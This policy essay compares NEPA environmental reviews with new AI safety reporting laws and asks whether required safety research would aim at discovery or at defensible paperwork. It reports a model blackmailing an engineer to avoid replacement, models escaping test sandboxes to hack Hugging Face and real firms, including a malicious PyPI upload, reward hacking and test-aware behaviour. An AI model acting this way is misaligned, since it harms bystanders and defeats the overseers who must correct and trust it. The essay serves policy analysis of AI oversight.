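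### Minimal effort or better reviews

Bookbinder predicted that the new remedy would give agencies an "irresistible incentive" to put as little effort as possible into their reviews. His example was a two-page statement finding no significant effects from a coal-fired power station in a poor neighbourhood. He doubted that anyone would sue over it, because a winner could get at best more paperwork. Sankar (2026) of Earthjustice similarly argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that NEPA would become almost impossible to enforce, especially against officials acting in bad faith.

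Supporters mostly talked about cost and delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Celebrates President Trump’s Signing of Permitting Reform into Law* (2026) blamed slow permits and "endless lawsuits" for making infrastructure expensive. Joule Post cited Resources for the Future research on wind and solar projects that had completed an impact statement. Those that opponents challenged took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 for the others. The extra 15 months add to financing costs, but some of the gap probably reflects the projects themselves, since the ones that attract lawsuits tend to be difficult. IFP added that the fear of a lawsuit keeps developers from proposing marginal projects at all. These unproposed projects are as hard to count as the harmful roads that NEPA may have prevented.

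The Act could also improve the quality of the reviews, which is a better argument for it than the Chamber's. The biologist who spent last winter studying bats could spend this one studying trout. The Act largely removes the legal danger that Bardach and Pugliaresi saw in candour, so an agency could admit what it does not know, give a range for the noise on Mill Lane, and write forty clear pages that a busy official would read.

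But being free to write a useful review doesn't give an agency a reason to write one. The new remedy does not change the "widgets" by which the Forest Service judged its line officers, and the biologist has lost most of the leverage that Serge Taylor thought the threat of a lawsuit gave her. The closest precedent is 1970, before the courts began enforcing the Act, when agencies wrote some statements of eight pages or fewer.

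Agencies in 1970, however, had few biologists and little of the professional culture they have today. When a survey asked Forest Service staff what made a review successful, they ranked full disclosure first. The Environmental Protection Agency still comments on impact statements, reporters still read some of them, and the Arnold & Porter memo predicted that NEPA would survive as part of "the analysis agencies prepare to defend those authorizations". Two-page statements for large power stations are therefore unlikely, at least while other permits can still be challenged. It seems more likely that agencies will write a thinner version of the usual document, with less fieldwork and the remaining defensive chapters aimed at whichever law still lets a court stop the project.

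Much depends on whether agencies have enough staff to do the reviews. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has long argued that agencies need to recruit and keep permitting specialists to speed up reviews. Instead, the federal workforce shrank by more than 200,000 during 2025. An agency with half its hydrologists and a two-year deadline will write a thin chapter on groundwater regardless of what the courts can do, and reforms meant to free those hydrologists from pointless work will achieve less if they have already left.

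### Letting a machine write the chapter

Agencies have turned to AI partly to fill that gap. In April 2025 the President told them to use technology as fully as possible in environmental reviews, and CEQ followed with a plan for shared data standards and software. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which assembled the NEPATEC collection, has built PermitAI for the Department of Energy, a set of tools that help staff search past reviews, sort public comments by subject and draft text. According to the summary by the Senate ENR and EPW Democrats, the Act of December 2026 also provides for prototype tools for environmental reviews and for an electronic permit system, with reports to Congress on its progress.

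The laboratory's researchers tested several leading language models in 2024 on questions about impact statements. The models did better when software first picked out the relevant passages than when they received the whole document, and better on yes-or-no questions than on open ones that required reasoning. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to current tools. The pattern still suggests that reviewers should look for mistakes in the comparison of alternatives, which is the most open question in a statement.

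Invented sources are a more familiar danger. In May 2025 a White House commission published a report on children's health that cited several nonexistent studies, and reporters found traces of ChatGPT in its reference list. The same could happen in an impact statement, which has hundreds of references and, under the new rules, fewer people with a reason to check them. A forecast that a program has adapted from an analysis of another river, in fluent and specific prose, is much harder to spot than a false citation, which a reader can look up, and the Act expressly lets agencies draw on the analysis of similar projects.

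AI also changes the hypothetical calculation in a way the Act's supporters may not have expected. If omitting the bat chapter carries an expected loss of 2,000 dollars, including it is a waste of money when it costs 40,000 dollars to write. If a program can draft it from published studies for 500 dollars, the agency should include it again, along with the other twenty-nine chapters. The page limits would only move the chapters to the appendices, which have no limit. Statements could therefore stay long even when agencies no longer fear judges, while fieldwork, which a language model cannot do, becomes the first thing to cut.

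The same software might also discover which layer of rock the town's wells draw on. The state may have held records showing this for years, in a filing system that no consultant had the budget to search. A program could read all of them in an afternoon, but someone at the agency would still have to decide to run the search.

### What to count from 2027

Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. A full statement started then may not appear until mid-2029, so the first figures after the Act will mostly cover documents that staff planned under the old rules. Page counts will come first and will be the least useful, because both sides expect the main text to shrink but disagree about which pages agencies will cut.

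| What to measure | If reviews become more useful | If agencies make minimal effort |
|---|---|---|
| Text on effects that are the same for every alternative | Falls | Falls |
| Text and data on effects that separate the alternatives | Holds steady or grows | Falls |
| New surveys and test drilling per statement | Moves to the issues that matter | Falls everywhere |
| Forecasts precise enough to check | Become more common | Become rarer |
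| Projects that change during the review | About as many, or more | Fewer |

Researchers would need to compare similar projects from before and after the Act, such as new highways through wetlands. They would also need to account for the loss of staff, the spread of AI and the *Seven County* ruling, all of which came within two years of the new remedy.

The Act still allows one useful comparison, between projects that also depend on a permit a court can cancel under another law and projects that face only NEPA. If Bookbinder is right that the remedy drives the effort, fieldwork should fall much further for the NEPA-only projects. If it falls equally for both, staffing or deadlines are a more likely cause.

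For each review that a court sends back to an agency, somebody should record how long the correction took, whether it found anything new, and whether the agency then changed the project, for example by moving a road or lengthening a bridge. If a few dozen corrections led to no changes, that would suggest that the new remedy only produces paperwork. A handful that did lead to changes would count heavily against Bookbinder's view.

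## 2018 to 2026: impact assessments and safety reports become duties for AI developers

While American lawmakers and judges were limiting the consequences for agencies of a poor impact statement, other lawmakers were extending the idea to software. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, proposed that public agencies write an "algorithmic impact assessment" before they buy or build a system that helps make decisions, such as who receives a benefit. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) took environmental assessment as one of its models. An agency would disclose which systems it used or planned to use, assess them for bias and other harm, answer public comments, and let people challenge a poor assessment. It would also give outside researchers access so that they could keep studying a system once it was in use, whereas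 NEPA gives nobody a comparable right to measure a highway's effects after it opens.

Canada's federal government introduced a simpler version in 2019. Before a department automates decisions about people, its staff answer about a hundred questions. Some concern risk, such as whether a wrong decision can be reversed, and others concern precautions. The risk answers add up to a score, which is reduced by 15 per cent if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions. The impact level, from I to IV, depends on which quarter of the possible range the final score falls in.

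Suppose a visa office's software scores 54 per cent, which is Level III, where a human must make the final decision. With enough precautions the score drops to about 46 per cent, or Level II, and the software may decide alone. The office therefore has a reason to add precautions, just as an American agency may promise mitigation to avoid a full impact statement. But the staff who want the software also answer the questions, and the office earns many points for precautions by having a procedure, whether or not it works.

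In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst considered what would happen if governments put such a duty on companies. He wrote that the duty aims both to make a company think about harm early enough to change its product and to leave a record from which regulators can learn what companies know and what they test. Drawing partly on NEPA, he warned that companies would interpret the duty in ways that suited them, through lawyers who want to avoid liability and managers who want to ship a product. He expected this to frustrate the first aim more than the second. Regulators can still learn from defensively written records which tests are common and which ones nobody runs.

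### New York City's missing audits

New York City soon placed a similar duty on private employers. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) called "first-in-the-nation", covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race, and must publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software recommends 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software.

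Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about half a year after the city began enforcing the law. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the duty applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without an audit may use no such software, may have concluded that its software is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who looked at the same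 companies found at least 17 possible violations. NEPA had fewer difficulties of this kind because outsiders can see when a highway department is building a road.

### What frontier developers must publish or file

The duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began with a failed bill. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and let the state sue over serious harm. He asked a group of scholars for advice instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know about their models and others can check it. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, put part of this into law. A legislative analysis for the California Assembly described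 the bill as "very light-touch".

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage.

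The law specifies which subjects a developer must address but lets the developer decide how to address them. A developer that sets a very high threshold for danger and keeps to it has complied. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes this objection to all the state laws of this type in its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. ARI had earlier complained, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must rely on reporters, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

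New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's law. Legislators removed the original bill's requirement that large developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York kept a stronger regulator than California has. The law firm DWT's guide to the Act, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules and charge large developers for its running costs.

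That office is still very small, having made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the deadline for large developers to register (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

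The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where needed.

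| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Main documents | Public framework, public report on each model | The same | Framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office |
| Risks from a company's own use of its models | Summary to the state every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Part of the framework and model reports |
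| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Share of resources for safety research | None | None | None |

The fines differ a great deal in practice. In California, only the Attorney General can seek one, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The law defines a large developer as one with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue, so a fine for one violation can be at most 0.2 per cent of revenue, and far less for the biggest companies. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict its access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

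Lawyers have begun to treat the new filings as a burden to minimize. DWT suggested that compliance teams consider asking New York to let them file the quarterly summaries less often. The advice is ordinary and lawful, but those summaries are the only regular information the state will get about models that the public has not seen.

Illinois has also passed a frontier law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. This is close to Selbst's second aim. By that standard, the law will not have worked if regulators in 2028 know no more about the risks than they did in 2025, even if the companies filed their documents on time.

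### Publishing, testing and research

A law can require a developer to publish a document, run specified tests, or spend a share of its resources on open-ended safety research. Only the last would require safety research in the full sense.

A developer whose model might help somebody make a nerve agent could have a duty to publish, to test or to do research. Under a duty to publish, it explains how it would decide whether the model is too dangerous. Under a duty to test, it asks the model several hundred chemistry questions and counts the answers that would help somebody make the agent. Under a duty to do research, it might pay a team for two years to find out whether models hide capabilities when they detect a test. The team may find nothing, or it may find that the previous year's test results can't be trusted.

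SB 53 and the RAISE Act are laws about publishing. They require testing only indirectly, because a company must run any test it promises in its framework. The EU code directly requires state-of-the-art tests. It also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is closer to research than anything in the two American laws. But this work concerns one model around the time of its release, so it isn't suited to problems that take years to solve or that affect every company's models.

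The code also requires a company to give the people responsible for risk "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the Commission's digital department. These people oversee and check risks but need not be researchers, and the company can largely decide what counts as "appropriate".

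Congress has not gone further, though three bills would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
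- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent checkers, but a company would need approval before it could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before use, including use within the company.

These are testing duties, and under the SAFE AI Act someone other than the developer would do the testing. The bill would also let the government require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it uses to develop them. Such a limit could free more staff and computers for safety research, but the company wouldn't have to use them that way. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

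The White House has moved sooner, and its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. These auditors can check a company's answers but may have no budget to investigate questions the company has not asked.

### The one-third proposal

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 other researchers proposed a duty much closer to required research. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A revised version appeared in *Science* in May 2024, with an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. Publications are a poor measure of spending because companies publish only some of their work, but unpublished work alone can't explain the gap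 between 3 per cent and a third.

No law in force has adopted a one-third share, or any other. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no such share in the federal bills either.

The nearest precedent is OpenAI's voluntary promise in July 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received close to that share. The promise was also weakly worded, because a fifth of the computing power a company has in 2023 may be a tiny fraction of what it has in 2026. A law that set a share would therefore have to specify the total it applies to and the date on which that total is measured.

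Governments have instead paid for some research themselves. New York announced a state research centre in November 2026 to study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster that researchers could use if California funds it. Public researchers can choose questions that a company would rather avoid, but they usually can't study an unreleased model, or look inside a released one, unless its developer lets them.

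### Long reports, short reports and vague ones

Developers published safety documents for several years before any law required them, so most of the evidence on the quality of these documents comes from voluntary ones. Only the documents from 2026 can show what companies disclose when the law requires it.

Safety reports vary widely in length and timing. In April 2025 Google published a six-page report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, some weeks after it had made the model available. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model ran to 120 pages the next month, and its reports passed 200 pages in 2026. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report and published one in August. These were competing models of broadly similar ability, so differences between them cannot explain the gap in length. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish no later than the day of release, which should end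 late reports, but a six-page report could still satisfy the law.

Part of every Californian report is boilerplate by design. The law requires each report to give the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, forms of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Customers may find this useful, but nobody would use it to decide whether to release a model. The summaries of risk assessments, which only large developers must include, are the part that could inform that decision.

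Nobody seems to have measured how much text developers reuse from one report to the next. This would be easy to do, since the reports are public and far fewer than impact statements. Researchers would have to distinguish repeated tests from repeated conclusions. Putting the same 500 questions to five models in a row helps readers see whether the risk is rising, but they should be suspicious if a company repeats the same conclusion word for word in all five reports while the scores climb.

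*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how specific the documents are. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. The researchers work for SaferAI, which wants stricter risk management, and AI developers lack the decades of accidents that aircraft makers can learn from. Still, many of the gaps were simple, such as not stating how much risk the company would accept.

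The reports on individual models have a related weakness. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers often list test scores and then declare a model safe without saying what score would have changed their minds. Vague wording similarly protected the writers of the American forecasts that Culhane audited.

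Vague wording in a safety framework matters more once the law requires the company to follow it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by omitting safeguards that its framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The framework was specific enough for an outsider to allege a violation, but too ambiguous for its text to settle whether one had occurred.

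A company can also change its promise. In the same month, Anthropic replaced a framework that had committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version dropped that firm commitment and added regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that pausing would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

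### When a finding changed a release

Some findings in these documents were specific and unflattering. Anthropic's 120-page report described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of the runs. The report also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found so much deception in an early version that it advised against releasing it. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. No law required Anthropic to publish these findings.

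Anthropic's tests for biological weapons also changed the conditions of the same release. The company could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic scientific training, so it switched on stricter security and filters that it had prepared for more dangerous models. In April 2026 it went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Selected organisations received access so that they could repair their systems first. OpenAI had delayed a model with downloadable weights in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released it in August after concluding that it did not cross the company's danger threshold. The delay let OpenAI run those tests while it could still act on a bad result, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

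Commercial pressure can also lead a company to override a warning. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI released it anyway. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them to a disturbing degree, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had no test for flattery at the time. The testers had noticed something relevant that nobody had asked about, which is how discoveries often begin, but the company gave more weight to its test and trial results.

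These cases come from what developers chose to disclose. Outsiders cannot count the models that a company quietly improved or abandoned after a bad test, or the bad results it left out of a report. ARI writes that federal officials now regularly prevent releases of frontier models, but on "unspecified criteria", so outsiders also cannot tell which test results, if any, led to those decisions.

The new duties did not cover the best-known finding of 2026. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said this was a mistake. The reason may be that a break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside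 the definition of a reportable incident. In New York's law, which follows California's, that definition covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The European Union had broader rules but learned of the break-in no sooner. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by Gao (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect a few days later, on 2 August. They let the AI Office demand documents, examine a model and order a company to correct a fault, so it could now investigate such an incident without waiting for the company to describe it.

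## Would required AI safety research aim at defensible reports or at discovery?

A regulator that can demand a company's documents will learn what the company has written down, but not what it never studied. This is the main reason to require companies to do research as well as to publish and test. Suppose a law made every frontier developer spend a fixed share of its resources on safety research and report the results each year to a regulator, which could accept or reject the report. Would the developers discover much?

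NEPA's history suggests that required AI safety research would aim at defensible reports rather than discovery. The company that must do the research also wants to release the model. The regulator can check the form of a report far more easily than it can judge whether the research found anything worth knowing. A damaging finding becomes evidence against the company that made it. If all three claims are true, a sensible manager will pay for research that is sure to pass review and unlikely to turn up anything serious.

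### The company that wants the release does the research

A company about to release a model would rather not find that it is dangerous, just as a highway department that prefers the northern route would rather not find trout there. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. The company had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, citing an internal survey on how people used the models. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. It also found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence that included its own tests.

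In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has an obvious reason to wait for clearer evidence.

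The August risk report that METR was reviewing also contained bad news. A summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its rating for two of four threats. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap at the time, and the gap affected its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. A company that wanted only a defensible document would have had little reason to disclose this. The conflict of interest may therefore affect how a company interprets doubtful evidence more than whether it publishes bad news, though outsiders see only the bad news it chooses to publish.

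### Form is cheaper to check than insight

The August report runs to 186 pages. An official with a list of required subjects could check it for completeness in an afternoon, while METR needed specialists, non-public material and its own test results to conclude that one survey proved little. The second step of the argument therefore holds, although serious review is feasible. METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026, though they were not equally thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

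A regulator might try to avoid judging research by setting a target, such as a lower rate of misbehaviour in a standard test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a target can mislead. The team, at Anthropic, had no regulator to satisfy and wanted to fix the problem that the blackmail experiment had exposed. In three invented scenarios, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

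The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of these examples. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so anyone who looked only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues warned that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

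In another set of examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one, but it improved the test score as much and gave the best overall result on a broader audit.

Training a model on cases like the test resembles writing an impact statement for a judge. In both, people improve what the reviewer looks at, and the rest may stay as it was. But the researchers could run a second test that the training had not covered, whereas Culhane's team had to wait years to see what happened after a harbour was dredged. A regulator could also run tests that the training had not covered, by keeping some of its tests secret. It would have to replace them regularly, because a developer learns something about a test each time its model takes it. Secrecy would also prevent outside scientists from pointing out faults in the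 tests.

### What prompted Anthropic to publish

In July 2026 Anthropic published findings that a purely defensive company would have withheld. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it.

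Anthropic began looking because its competitor disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic started reviewing about 141,000 of its own test runs on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and published them on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months. None of the affected organisations had noticed the break-ins.

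Anthropic found a fourth incident because it was preparing for an outside review. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the first search had missed. These transcripts showed a break-in from January.

The company's reasons for publishing are harder to establish. It had to warn the victims, so the story might have come out anyway, and OpenAI's announcement had made silence look worse. Anthropic also wants the industry to slow down together, and the incidents support its case. Some people saw a sales pitch. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta summed up the company's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Most of these reasons would not apply if a company's laboratory tests found a flaw that had hurt nobody and that no rival had admitted to.

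The first account was also milder than the second. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis in a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

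Anthropic attributed the earlier mistake to its hurry to disclose. It could correct itself freely because nobody had required the July account. Under a research duty, a company that had filed the milder diagnosis with a regulator, and might be fined for errors, would have had a reason to defend it. The case shows that damaging findings can come out without a legal duty, and a badly designed duty could make companies slower to revise them. But it also supports the pessimists, because Anthropic did not search until a rival's disclosure gave it a reason to.

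### Two projects under three sets of rules

The rules could change what a company studies. In a hypothetical case, a research director has the budget for one project on a new model. She could run a routine evaluation, asking the model a standard set of questions and counting the dangerous answers. Or she could run an exploratory experiment to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

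The regulator accepts 95 per cent of routine evaluations, which find a serious flaw 1 per cent of the time. Exploratory experiments find one 15 per cent of the time, but the regulator accepts only 40 per cent of them, because its staff often cannot tell a good experiment that found nothing from a wasted year. Suppose that acceptance adds 1 to the company's score, and that each flaw it reports subtracts 5 for delay, bad publicity and legal trouble. The first row of the table gives the resulting scores.

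| Rules | Routine evaluation | Exploratory experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance earns 1, a reported flaw costs 5 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.40 − 0.75 = −0.35 |
| Completing a pre-specified test earns 1, a confirmed flaw earns 3 at no cost | 1 + 0.03 = 1.03 | 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 |
| The same, but a flaw also costs 5 | 1 + 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.98 | 1 + 0.45 − 0.75 = 0.70 |

Under the first set of rules, the director chooses the routine evaluation even if she is curious about the other question. In the second row, the company writes down its question and method in advance and gets full credit for carrying out the plan, whatever the result. It also earns 3 for each flaw that somebody else confirms and loses nothing for finding one, so the director chooses the exploratory experiment. In the third row, the company again loses 5 for finding a flaw, and she goes back to the routine evaluation.

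If the company gets full credit for completing either project, the exploratory one is the better choice only if finding a flaw earns the company more than it costs. This ignores the cost of the work itself. If the experiment cost 0.42 more to run, its advantage in the second row would disappear. Without full credit for completion, a modest reward for finding flaws is not enough. Under the original rule on acceptance, a flaw would have to earn the company almost 4 more than it cost before the experiment became the better choice.

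A government can reduce part of the 5 by promising not to fine a company for a flaw that the company found, reported and repaired, or by barring the report from being used as evidence against the company in court. It can do little about journalists, customers or the lost weeks. If it instead raised the reward above 5, a company could profit by leaving easy flaws in a model and then "discovering" them.

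A safer approach is to make it more expensive to miss a flaw. The model has the same flaws whichever project the director picks, so if she chooses the routine one, there is an extra 14 per cent chance that a serious flaw stays hidden. Suppose an outsider or an accident then reveals it with a probability of one in five, at a cost to the company of 10. The expected loss is

0.14 × 0.20 × 10 = 0.28,

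which is exactly the gap between the two projects in the third row. Anything that makes outside detection likelier, or its consequences worse, now favours the experiment. OpenAI's announcement in July probably had this effect on Anthropic, by showing that such incidents happened and that other people were now looking for them.

The rule on pre-specified tests also has a weakness, because some discoveries come from noticing something odd during other work and can't be planned. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff saw a model in training write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The company treated this as a sign of reward hacking, or earning the reward in training without doing the task properly. A law that credited only planned tests would exclude such observations, so it should also let companies submit unplanned findings for confirmation. Another weakness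 is that a company that writes the plan alone can specify a dull test and still earn its 1.

### Where NEPA is a poor guide

Researchers can put an AI model back into the same situation hundreds of times, whereas a highway department builds a bypass only once and can't rerun the project to check its forecast of the effect on a river's trout. In its July account, Anthropic drew some comfort from the newest of the three models, which had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. For the September study, researchers restarted the model from that point many times. It stopped in only about 5 or 6 per cent of the reruns, so the good behaviour had largely been luck.

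Researchers can also give different models the same task. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two later models. These rates may not match behaviour outside the laboratory, because the later models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

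Anyone with access to the models could repeat such a test, so a company that reported a flattering result would risk being contradicted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, described four more ways frontier models misbehave when acting alone, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. One of the researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. But outsiders can usually test only the released version of a model, and companies retire old models, so replication depends on somebody keeping the tested model available.

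Developers also want some safety results for commercial reasons. A model that cheats in training may well cheat on a customer's program. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes expensive steps that the company took months before the July incidents. The company threw away three days of training after seeing the notes to "the reviewer". In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

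Even so, the work was incomplete. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use too long. The company had also checked outside partners' tests less closely than its own systems, and the break-ins happened in a partner's tests. A research duty would add little if companies met it with work they would have done anyway. The duty would be most useful for questions whose answers protect people other than the customer, such as the owners of the 15 systems that installed the malicious package. Companies also have reason to leave expensive questions about AI in general to their rivals, since everyone can use the answer once someone publishes it.

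A regulator could also oversee a research duty, whereas NEPA has had only opponents and judges to enforce it. Unlike a judge, a regulator can visit during the work, ask for another experiment and come back a month later. ARI proposes standing teams of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. They would check whether a company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. They would also have to report any imminent danger that neither the framework nor the government's standards had covered, which would give them a reason to look beyond both.

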